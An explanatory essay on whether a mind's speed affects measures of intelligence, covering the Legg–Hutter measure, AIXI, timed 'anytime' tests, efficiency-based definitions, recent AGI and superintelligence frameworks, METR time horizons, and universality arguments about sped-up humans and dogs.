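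The weighted sum favours agents that earn reward across many environments. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because it earns little reward outside chess, which is just one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions have earned reward, because that program gets a little reward in almost every environment.

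### Why a pure speed-up leaves the score unchanged

Suppose a mind has a twin that runs a million times faster and is otherwise identical. Given the same history of observations, rewards and actions, both choose the same next action or, if they choose partly by chance, have the same probability of choosing each action. They therefore have the same policy, π.

In the same environment, both minds have the same chance of receiving any given first observation, and they respond to it in the same way. The environment's next move depends only on the history so far, which records the order of events but not how long they took. After the same history, both minds therefore have the same chance of receiving any given observation and reward, and they again respond in the same way. Repeating this step shows that every possible course of events is equally likely for both minds, so they have the same expected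 total reward, V(π, μ).

This holds in every environment. The weights depend on the environments and not on the agent, so the two sums are equal.

The argument works because the formal environment produces no result until the agent acts. In the coin game as Legg and Hutter first describe it, the player has to guess before the coins settle, which with real coins would mean within a second or so. The formal version has no such deadline, so a player could take a century to guess. Dennett's machine made of beer cans would score exactly as high as a faster machine that made the same guesses.

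Legg and Hutter write that intelligence involves learning "as quickly as possible", but they measure speed in turns. They compare an agent that immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2 a turn, and then earns 1.0 a turn. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. These totals are the same whether a turn lasts a nanosecond or a year.

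Two well-known disputes about the measure don't affect this result. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the length of a description. Both disputes concern the weights given to environments, and two minds that earn the same reward in every environment get the same score under any weights.

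### What a larger thinking budget can change

The result no longer holds if the fast mind uses its speed to think longer, because it may then choose different actions. That would give it a different policy and possibly a different score.

*Universal Intelligence* describes a game set on a playground slide. On each turn, an agent at the bottom can rest, which earns a small reward, or climb, which earns nothing. An agent that has climbed slides down on the next turn and earns 16 times the reward for resting on that turn. All rewards halve from one turn to the next, which keeps the total below 1. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom forever. An agent that looks two turns ahead climbs whenever it can and collects about 5.3 times as much in total. Looking further ahead takes more computation on every move, so an agent that can do more computation per move can look further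 ahead.

More thought doesn't help in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" At first, a player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has seen the pattern and says yes again, but this time the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't seen the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows. Better reasoning should still help on average across all environments, with simpler ones given more weight.

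However, the gain in score may be tiny. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) calculate in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the 16 or so simplest environments, those with a complexity of 4 bits or less, carry about 95 per cent of the weight. If an ordinary adult already gets the maximum score in those, a thousand years of extra thought per move could improve only the remaining 5 per cent. Deep Blue with a million times the computing power would still score very low, because all the extra searching would go into chess. So Υ can rank one mind above another, but the size of the gap between two capable minds is a poor measure of how differently they would perform on hard problems.

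AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before he and Legg devised the measure, has the highest possible Υ by construction. On each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far. It then works through all the possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI at any speed. AIXI needs the complexity K of every environment, and K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take any description and always return the length of the shortest equivalent one. Faster hardware only shortens calculations that would eventually finish, so it cannot make K computable, but it can run better approximations of AIXI. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention one that learned noughts and crosses and a version of *Pac-Man* from scratch, working out the rules only from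 rewards.

The idea remains influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI", the ideal that AIXI formalises, at the far end of its scale of machine intelligence.

### Legg and Hutter on efficiency

Other researchers had included limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as adapting to an environment while having insufficient knowledge and resources.

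Legg and Hutter reply that adding limits on computing power to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to it, and the definition needn't mention it. If it is avoidable, because someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was much smaller.

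Legg and Hutter apply the same principle to an old objection by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They say that if the machine succeeded across a wide range of environments, they would not care how it did so. But they consider efficiency important for engineers, and describe maximizing intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research.

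The claim that resource limits are superfluous is the weaker part of this reply. In the real world, slow thinking usually hurts because something happens before the thinker has finished. In the formula, the environment waits for each move, so a machine that needed a trillion years to choose would score as if it had chosen instantly. The limits that Legg and Hutter call part of reality therefore don't affect the score. The rat is a stronger case, but it concerns brain size, and the intuition may not carry over to speed, since some people would call the rat cleverer if it solved in a second what takes a person a day.

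The measure does favor agents that learn from few observations, which Legg and Hutter suggest calling "data efficient", because they collect more reward than agents that need many. A mistake therefore lowers an agent's score only if the agent makes it in the environment rather than in its head. Suppose a safe has 10,000 possible combinations, and the reward for opening it shrinks with each wrong attempt. An agent that tries them by hand will lose most of the reward. If a riddle on the door gives away the combination, another agent can test all 10,000 against the riddle in its head and then open the safe at the first attempt. It earns as much as an agent that saw the answer at once, though it did thousands of times the work.

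In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang responds to Legg and Hutter's objection. He traces it to the view that intelligence is optimisation, in which a shortage of knowledge or resources is only a drawback. In his own theory, intelligence is coping with that shortage. AIXI has unlimited computation, so under this theory it would be a poor model of intelligence rather than its highest form.

Orseau and Ring (2012) argue in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* that neither AIXI nor Legg's measure is a practical theory of AI, since both ignore the limits on computation. They point to Stuart Russell's alternative, "bounded optimality", which accounts for those limits by defining the ideal as the best program a given machine can run. By that standard, a pure speed-up could count against a mind. The best program for a slow computer will probably be a poor one for a computer a million times faster,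 because it gives the same answers even though the faster machine has time to find better ones.

### Putting a clock in the test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept most of the Legg–Hutter approach but question whether a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They think it goes too far to treat speed and intelligence as independent, though they acknowledge the usual answer from psychology that dull people fail at hard problems even with unlimited time. A system that quickly produces a reasonable action, and improves it if given longer, seems to them more adaptable than one that takes ages to produce anything good. They also argue that ignoring time makes building an intelligent machine look easier than it is, since a program could then search blindly through every possibility.

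A test could account for time without changing the Legg–Hutter formula. The environment could send observations at a steady rate, and an agent still thinking would count as having chosen "no action". The slow twin would then have a different policy from the fast one, because its history would contain long runs of "no action", and the two could score differently. But somebody would have to decide how much real time passes between observations. Both twins would answer comfortably if the interval were a thousand years, and both would miss thousands of observations before their first reply if it were a nanosecond. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider a setting of a few seconds too anthropomorphic for a universal test.

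They also consider letting the agent act as often as it likes until a fixed time runs out. If the test adds up the rewards, this favours acting quickly. An agent that acts 1,000 times a second and does only slightly better than chance, earning 0.01 per action on average, collects 600 points in a minute. A careful agent that earns 0.9 per action but acts once a second collects 54.

Averaging the rewards over the number of actions corrects this, giving the hasty agent 0.01 and the careful one 0.9. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also use balanced environments, in which rewards run from −1 to 1 and random behaviour earns zero in the long run.

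An agent can exploit averages too, by acting at random, very fast, until its average happens to rise above zero, and then doing nothing for the rest of the test. If each random action is equally likely to earn 1 or −1, half of such agents will stop after one action, with a perfect average of 1.

To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle. If it completed *n* actions, the last of them at time *t*, and the test lasted *τ*, they average only the first *n* × *t* / *τ* actions, rounded down. An agent that acts ten times in the first ten seconds of a 40-second test gets credit for only its first two actions. An agent that makes one lucky guess and stops gets nothing, because any fraction of one action rounds down to zero.

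The remaining problem is how much time to allow, since the agent might be a person, a chimpanzee or a program that replies in microseconds. Their solution is an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any point to get an estimate that improves the longer the test runs. The agent starts with one microsecond in a very simple environment. Each later round uses a new environment and lasts 50% longer than the one before. The new environment is more complex if the agent has just done well and simpler if it has done badly. The score is the average reward over all the rounds.

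We can estimate how much a speed-up helps on this test. Suppose one mind needs 100 seconds for each answer, and an otherwise identical mind that runs a million times faster needs 0.0001 seconds. Suppose also that each earns an average of 0.5 in any round long enough for two answers, and nothing in shorter rounds. The faster mind starts to score in round 15, less than a thousandth of a second into the test, while the slower one starts in round 49, more than nine minutes in.

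| Length of test | Rounds completed | Slow mind's score | Fast twin's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 52 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Ten years | 80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| No end | Unlimited | Approaches 0.5 | Approaches 0.5 |

In practice neither mind would keep earning 0.5, because the environments would get harder as it succeeded. But the pattern fits Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's statement that speed matters less the longer their test lasts. The twin's total advantage is 34 extra rounds, however long the test lasts. Each doubling of speed adds only about 1.7 rounds, and a mind that already answers well within the opening microsecond would gain nothing from more speed.

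The size of the advantage also depends on settings that could easily have been different. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe chose a starting time of one microsecond with current machines in mind, and mention that the test could in principle start at 10<sup>−43</sup> seconds, the shortest physically meaningful time. If it started at one second, the twin would lead by about 14 rounds rather than 34. The time pressure is also mild, because although time runs out while the agent thinks, as in chess, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts.

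Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a second version of the test that limits the number of actions instead of the time. They point out that two agents that behave identically at different speeds should get the same result on this version, while the faster one should do better on the timed version. They recommend giving an unfamiliar agent both. If it does badly on the timed version and very well on the other, the examiner can conclude that it is intelligent but very slow. They also mention the option of reporting two numbers, one for potential intelligence and one for speed, which is close to what Chalmers suggested for settling the argument over the word.

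### Dividing by what the mind uses up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, instead proposed measuring intelligence by taking a system's "optimization power", roughly its ability to steer events towards outcomes it prefers, and "dividing by the resources used". One commenter on his post rejected the proposal.

In a 2012 essay on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also suggested penalising the use of resources. In the LessWrong discussion *draft of muehlhauser and salamon intelligence explosion*, a reader objected to the heading "Increased computational resources". The reader wrote, "Surely this doesn't increase intelligence just optimization power", and told them to stick to their own definitions. The reader has a point, because if intelligence is achievement divided by resources, doubling a machine's computing power makes it more intelligent only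 if it achieves more than twice as much.

Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines two measures of intelligence, both inspired by Legg and Hutter. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, weighted by how much each goal and environment matters in practice, since people and real AI systems are partly specialised. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts this for the computational resources the agent uses.

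In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it already knows. A chess program that has played a hundred million games may be very skilful, but someone who plays decently after fifty games has shown more intelligence by Chollet's definition.

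Efficiency measures can distinguish the pupil who paired the numbers from the one who added very fast, which Υ can't do on that sum alone. The pupil who saw the pairs needed far fewer operations. AI researchers measure progress in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithmic efficiency as the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and report that the computation needed to train a system to a 2012 standard of image recognition has since fallen about threefold a year. Programmers achieved this by finding better methods, so it didn't depend on improvements in chips.

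But dividing performance by resources used can also lower the score for careful thought. On Artificial Analysis' figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 4.2 index points per million tokens at low effort and 1.0 at max. By this measure, the same model would be about four times as intelligent when it thinks less and gets more wrong. A pocket calculator might score higher than either setting because it uses so few resources. Anyone who uses such a measure therefore also has to set a minimum standard of performance or compare only systems that perform equally well.

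### The same twins, scored six ways

The twins do perform equally well, so that difficulty doesn't arise, and the only remaining choice is what to divide by. Suppose both take a 100-question exam and get 80 right if they have time to finish. Both prepared by studying the same 1,000 worked examples. Each answer takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which the slow mind performs in 100 seconds and the fast one in 0.0001 seconds. The slow mind's computer draws 20 watts.

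| How we score the exam | Slow mind | Fast twin | Effect of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no time limit | 80 | 80 | None |
| Right answers, one second per question | 0 | 80 | Rises |
| Right answers per worked example studied | 0.08 | 0.08 | None |
| Right answers per 10<sup>18</sup> operations | 8 | 8 | None |
| Right answers per second | 0.008 | 8,000 | Rises a millionfold |
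| Right answers per kilojoule | 0.4 | 0.4 if each operation uses as much energy as before | Depends on the hardware |

The bottom four rows are all efficiency scores, but they give different results. Chollet's definition is closest to the row for worked examples, where the twins score the same because they learned the same amount from the same material. Kurzweil's mention of time points to the row for seconds, where the fast twin scores a million times higher. Goertzel's "computational resources" could mean operations, which would give the twins equal scores, or processor time, which would give the fast twin a higher one. Even a formula that includes "time" may not depend on speed. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count an environment's running time as part of its complexity, but they measure it in steps of computation because, they argue, a thing's complexity can't depend on the speed of the machine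 that runs it.

With a deadline of one second per question, a twin only 100 times faster than the slow mind would finish just in time and get its 80 marks, and the remaining factor of 10,000 in speed would add nothing. A score per second rises in proportion to speed. The anytime test falls between these two, since each doubling of speed adds the same small amount until the mind is faster than the opening round requires.

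The result for energy depends on engineering. The slow mind uses 2,000 joules per answer. If the fast twin uses the same energy per operation, it also needs 2,000 joules, but it uses them in a ten-thousandth of a second and so draws 20 megawatts while it thinks. If running the chips that fast made each operation use ten times as much energy, the fast twin's score would fall to 0.04 right answers per kilojoule. If it ran on newer chips that needed a tenth of the energy, its score would rise to 4. The slow mind's score would also rise to 4 if its owner moved it to the same chips and kept it at its old speed.

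## Do current definitions and tests of AGI and superintelligence count speed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Recent definitions and tests of AGI and superintelligence treat speed in quite different ways. Wherever speed affects the result, though, a mind only has to be fast enough, and thinking faster than that doesn't raise its score.

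### Ten points out of a hundred

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score a system out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities, including speed. Speed therefore counts as much as reasoning or mathematics. They took it from human testing. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on test results, lists processing speed and reaction speed among the broad human abilities.

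The speed component has ten subtests, worth one point each:

- Perceptual search: finding targets in a text or picture, such as every "x" in a passage.
- Perceptual comparison: spotting differences between things side by side, such as two lists of names.
- Reading speed: taking in a passage with full comprehension.
- Writing speed: copying out as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds.
- Number facility: doing sums such as 9 × 10 × 11.
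- Simple reaction time: saying "hello" as soon as the instruction ends.
- Choice reaction time: picking the right response from several, such as L for an arrow that points left and R for one that points right.
- Inspection time: noticing a small difference, such as one changed letter in a long string.
- Comparison speed: judging two things on one quality, such as whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger.
- Pointer fluency: moving a mouse, real or virtual, to do something like closing a row of browser tabs.

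An AI earns each point by being at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. It gets nothing extra for being a thousand times faster, and any time it spends thinking before it answers counts against it. All ten tasks are easy, so the component measures how quickly an AI does simple things and doesn't show how quickly it could solve a hard problem.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored 3 out of 10 on the speed component, with one point each for reading, writing and arithmetic. Several of the other speed subtests involve images or sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle and GPT-5 handled slowly. The total score rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5, with none of the improvement coming from speed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it replies. A model could lose the point for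 saying "hello" promptly because of this delay, even if the same reasoning helped it with harder questions elsewhere in the test.

Speed also affects a few points outside its own component. Six depend on how quickly and easily a system comes up with ideas from memory, one on how well it scans a complicated scene, and one on whether it can hold a conversation without long delays. A machine that gave flawless answers but took a week to produce each one would lose at least ten points, and perhaps as many as 18.

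### Measured everywhere, but not a faculty

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. The list includes perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, but not speed. Testers would give an AI the same tasks as a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms.

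Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, because the time someone takes to solve a problem depends on their strategy and on how well they connect the problem to what they already know. But speed also depends on hardware and network speed, so they don't think it fits well as a cognitive faculty. Timing a quick system doesn't reveal whether it has a better method or only faster hardware.

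They still want testers to measure response speed across all the faculties, because a correct answer can come too late. A self-driving car, for example, has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it. Even when nothing is urgent, a system that fixes a bug or books a flight in a minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours.

The argument about hardware is in tension with their recommendation to test a whole AI system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the calculator counts as part of the system, it is hard to see why a faster chip shouldn't count too.

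A better reason to keep speed separate is that a system's speed can change while all its answers stay the same. A faster chip may only make those answers arrive sooner, whereas giving a person a calculator changes some of their answers.

### Ten times faster than the experts

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system about as intelligent as the median person, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They base both concepts on the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives the same score to two systems that differ only in speed, but they don't use it to calculate an exact threshold.

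Genewein and colleagues describe an ASI as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem. The experts would have only the technology of 2010, so they couldn't build an ASI to solve the problem for them. Genewein and colleagues add that an ASI would also do the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

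This definition of ASI therefore includes speed, although it starts from the Legg–Hutter measure, which ignores it. Suppose two systems give identical answers, better than the experts', but one takes a year and the other takes five. The Legg–Hutter measure ranks them equally, but only the faster one meets the full definition of an ASI. Moving the slower one to a computer five times as fast could make it an ASI too.

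Genewein and colleagues offer the exact figure as an illustration, so it shouldn't be given much weight. They may also expect any ASI to be fast, because they list faster thinking and faster input and output among the advantages that digital minds gain as computers improve. They allow that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad range of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between AGI and ASI, and they set no speed requirement for it.

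### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", one of the best-known measures of AI progress. The result is given in hours, but it measures human working time rather than the model's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) originally defined it as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

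To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks that lack reliable human times. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes humans, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 per cent.

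A model with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes or all day to finish a task that takes people two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up, so their lead comes largely from taking fewer actions rather than from doing each one faster.

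In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under two hours to more than 20. The same note put horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

METR's original plot showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, models designed new AI evaluations,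 but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

A model can't lengthen its METR time horizon by completing many short tasks quickly. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

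METR's time horizons depend directly on how fast its human testers work. If METR had timed people who worked a million times faster, it would have given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 0.017 seconds instead of 4 hours 49 minutes for the same performance. Real people differ much less, but the effect is still noticeable. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would shift equally and the rate of growth would stay the same.

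### One engineer at two speeds

Suppose a software engineer reads and copies text slightly more slowly than the average well-educated adult, but reaches the average on the other eight speed subtests. She reasons better than 70 per cent of people and succeeds at half of the METR tasks that take skilled professionals 40 hours. Her twin is an emulation of her brain that runs a million times faster and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. The table assumes that the twin's thinking differs from hers only in speed.

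| Measure | Engineer | Fast twin |
|---|---|---|
| Speed component in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | 8 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Reasoning in Burnell and colleagues' profile, with no time limit | Better than 70% of people | Better than 70% of people |
| Burnell and colleagues' separate measurement of response speed | Within the human range | Far above the human range |
| Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues start from | Unchanged | Unchanged |
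| METR's time horizon, with no time limit | 40 hours | 40 hours |

The twin gains two points on the AGI score, but a speed-up of perhaps 50 per cent would have added the same two. An engineer who already read and typed at average speed would gain nothing in the speed component. Slowing the original engineer down by a factor of a million would change the score far more, because she would lose all eight of her points.

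Time limits could change two of the rows. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to do the tasks under the same conditions. They mention instructions, response format and tools, but not time. If a reasoning test had a tight deadline, the twin would finish questions that the engineer leaves blank, and would outscore some of the people who score higher than the engineer.

METR stops each attempt after a certain amount of time or a certain number of tokens. If the time limit were eight hours, the engineer would fail any task that took her longer, and her horizon would shrink. The twin would need less than a second for a 40-hour task. A token limit restricts how much a mind can think rather than how long it can take, so running faster wouldn't help the twin stay within it.

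It is harder to say whether the twin counts as an ASI. If it only gives the engineer's answers sooner, it does not, because she can't outperform tens of thousands of experts. But it could also use its speed to think for longer. Ten thousand experts who work for ten years put in 100,000 years of work, and 50,000 experts put in 500,000. Genewein and colleagues would allow the twin one year, in which it could put in a million years of work. That is more than the experts' total, but nobody can tell from the definition whether an ordinary engineer could produce better results than the experts by thinking for a million years.

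### Should speed have a score of its own?

One reason to include a speed component is that a machine that took a month to say "hello" could still get full marks for knowledge and reasoning on untimed tests. It would be odd to say that such a machine matched a well-educated adult, who can hold a conversation and cross a road. A separate component also distinguishes slowness from poor reasoning, which would look the same if speed counted only through time limits on other tests.

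The main objection is that faster chips could raise the score of an unchanged model. GPT-5 missed seven of the ten speed points. If slowness was all that held it back on those subtests, a faster computer would have raised its total from 57 to 64 without improving its answers. GPT-5 earned the same number of points, seven, for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 had earned none. Psychologists who test people don't face this problem, because a person's brain can't be swapped for a faster one.

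Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for speed beyond the human average, so better chips can't raise a system's speed score once it reaches that speed. This suits a definition of human-level AI, which is meant to check that nothing important is missing. It would be much less suitable for ranking minds above human level, because a copy of a human engineer running ten times faster would get the same ten points for speed as one running a million times faster.

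Adding a score for speed to the scores for other abilities is harder to defend. A system with every human ability except speed would score about 90, and so would one with every ability except long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the system without memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. The slow system might still be good at work that isn't urgent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one option, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

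Given the profile, the disagreement with Burnell and colleagues is fairly small. Both groups would report a system's speed, but only Hendrycks and colleagues would include it in a total. Leaving it out seems better, because then improved hardware alone can't raise the total.

Measuring speed everywhere would still be difficult. METR doesn't publish how long agents take to complete its tasks, because the times vary greatly depending on which company runs the model and how the tester sets up the agent. A useful speed figure would have to specify the model, the hardware, the settings (such as GPT-6 Astra's effort level and fast mode) and probably the price.

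## Could a fast enough ordinary mind do whatever a better mind can do?

There is a short argument that it could. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that moves along a paper tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. One version, the universal Turing machine, can carry out any computation if it has the right program and enough tape. A person with a pencil can do everything this machine does, since each step is just reading a symbol, perhaps changing it, and moving to the next square. So if a better mind's thinking is a kind of computation, an ordinary person could work through all of it by hand, and if she were fast enough, she would finish when the better mind did.

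In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. His argument relied on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can. He also assumed that brains are mechanical in this sense, which the physicist Roger Penrose denies. On these assumptions, a person with enough scrap paper, time and patience could do what a superintelligence does, "provided she run an appropriate program". Bostrom guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise, perhaps a few facts about the layout of a neural network plus a simple learning rule. If not, she could read it off the scrap paper.

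### Twenty poodles

Bostrom thought that uploaded dogs could perform "amazing feats of genius" by carrying out the steps of a computer program. In his thought experiment, a trainer spends a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine. Each dog receives its input from coloured lights and responds by pushing with a paw. Engineers then upload the dogs' brains to a gigantic computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. The tape also holds the instructions, so the dogs don't have to remember them. The program could be a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

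He offered this as a fun idea to get comments, but it shows how little the argument requires of the mind doing the work, since a poodle that can tell red from green would be enough.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch defends a more ambitious version of the argument. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he writes that human brains can think anything that artificial general intelligences can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both. He means that people could understand whatever a better mind understands, not just laboriously execute its program without following it.

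He gives his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One, about hardware, is that the brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run. These limits matter, and Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Many cases of it would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve.

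Deutsch's other reason is a reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand things that we never could, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch argues that if the aliens had a special brain part for such concepts, it could only be another computer, and a device that computed the same signals could do the same job in a human head. He adds in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people have used pencil and paper for centuries to increase their speed and memory (quoted in the LessWrong discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*).

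On this view, people are "universal explainers", able in principle to create and grasp any explanation. They still differ in what they know and want, as well as in speed and memory. Deutsch gives the example of a friend who has the brain to learn Mandarin and would like to speak it, but will never want to enough to go through the learning.

Patel is doubtful. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, unless they have serious brain defects, though they might have to absorb a whole culture first. If Patel is right to doubt this, Deutsch's argument fails well below the level of superintelligence, since adults who can't find the date have already had decades to learn.

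### The fast-thinking dog

Vernor Vinge, however, doubted that a sped-up dog would ever reach a human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), AI researcher Toby Walsh built on this example to argue against the idea that machine intelligence will run away exponentially. He wrote that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, and that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed might not replace.

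Vinge's dog and Bostrom's poodles don't conflict, because the dog thinks its own thoughts faster while the poodles carry out a program someone else supplied. Vinge says in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before it was sped up. Deutsch tells Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human mind, but that installing one would take intricate changes at the level of neurons. All three would expect very little from an animal whose mind was sped up but otherwise unchanged.

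*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) restates Walsh's argument as the stronger claim that no increase in speed would ever let a dog beat a decent human at chess. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) says nobody knows this. He argues that a dog might learn to play a decent game given thousands of years of training, since its neural network is very similar to ours. He points out that people missing much of their brain have had nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are quite general. He also compares the dog to Intel's 286 processor of the 1980s, which was too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

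These replies mostly credit speed with gains that come from something else. A faster 286 recognises speech because a programmer has written speech recognition software for it. Thousands of years of training would change what the dog knows, and a trainer would have to keep devising the lessons. The patients with missing brain tissue had human brains, so their cases are weak evidence about dogs. But Yampolskiy is right that Walsh's claim about the dog is an intuition that nobody can test without an accurate simulation of a dog.

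Everitt and colleagues reply that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the argument. An emulated person already has the program that the dog lacks, so the dog matters only as an analogy. If an ordinary person compares to some better mind as a dog compares to a person, a sped-up person will miss that mind's insights however long she thinks.

Yampolskiy suggests that the analogy may fail because a person with unlimited resources can compute anything that a universal Turing machine can, which would make the human level special. But Bostrom's poodles can do that too, so this kind of universality doesn't separate people from dogs. Deutsch needs a stronger kind, the ability to create explanations, which he denies that animals have. Patel asks him about a cat that climbs onto a worktop and leaps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors open. Deutsch attributes the leap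 to a very sophisticated inborn program and says that a cat could never tell a story. If he is wrong and creativity comes in degrees, as Patel suspects, other minds could have more of it than people do.

### Running a better mind without being one

The obvious reply to the poodle argument is that the intelligence belongs to the program. The dogs are no more geniuses than the man in Searle's Chinese room is a Chinese speaker. We can check this by changing one part at a time. If we replace the poodles with trained pigeons and keep the same tape, the dog house gives the same brilliant answers. With the original poodles and a tape for working out sales tax, it works out sales tax. What the dog house can do depends on the tape, and the animals affect only how fast it works and how often it makes mistakes.

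A mind's direct reach is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach is what it can do by first building tools or other minds. The universality argument shows that a fast ordinary mind has an enormous indirect reach, but does not establish anything about its direct reach. For example, a person who simulates a better physicist by hand has built another mind, and may not understand any of the physics it produces.

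A person has an advantage over a poodle because she can learn from the program she follows. The pupil who added the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one could learn the trick of pairing them and then use it himself. Deutsch's view is plausible for methods like this, which are short enough to grasp, but harder to believe for a program that specifies an entire mind. The human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and a list of their strengths, at 1,000 to a sheet, would make a stack of paper about 10,000 kilometres high. A person could follow such a list without learning much from it.

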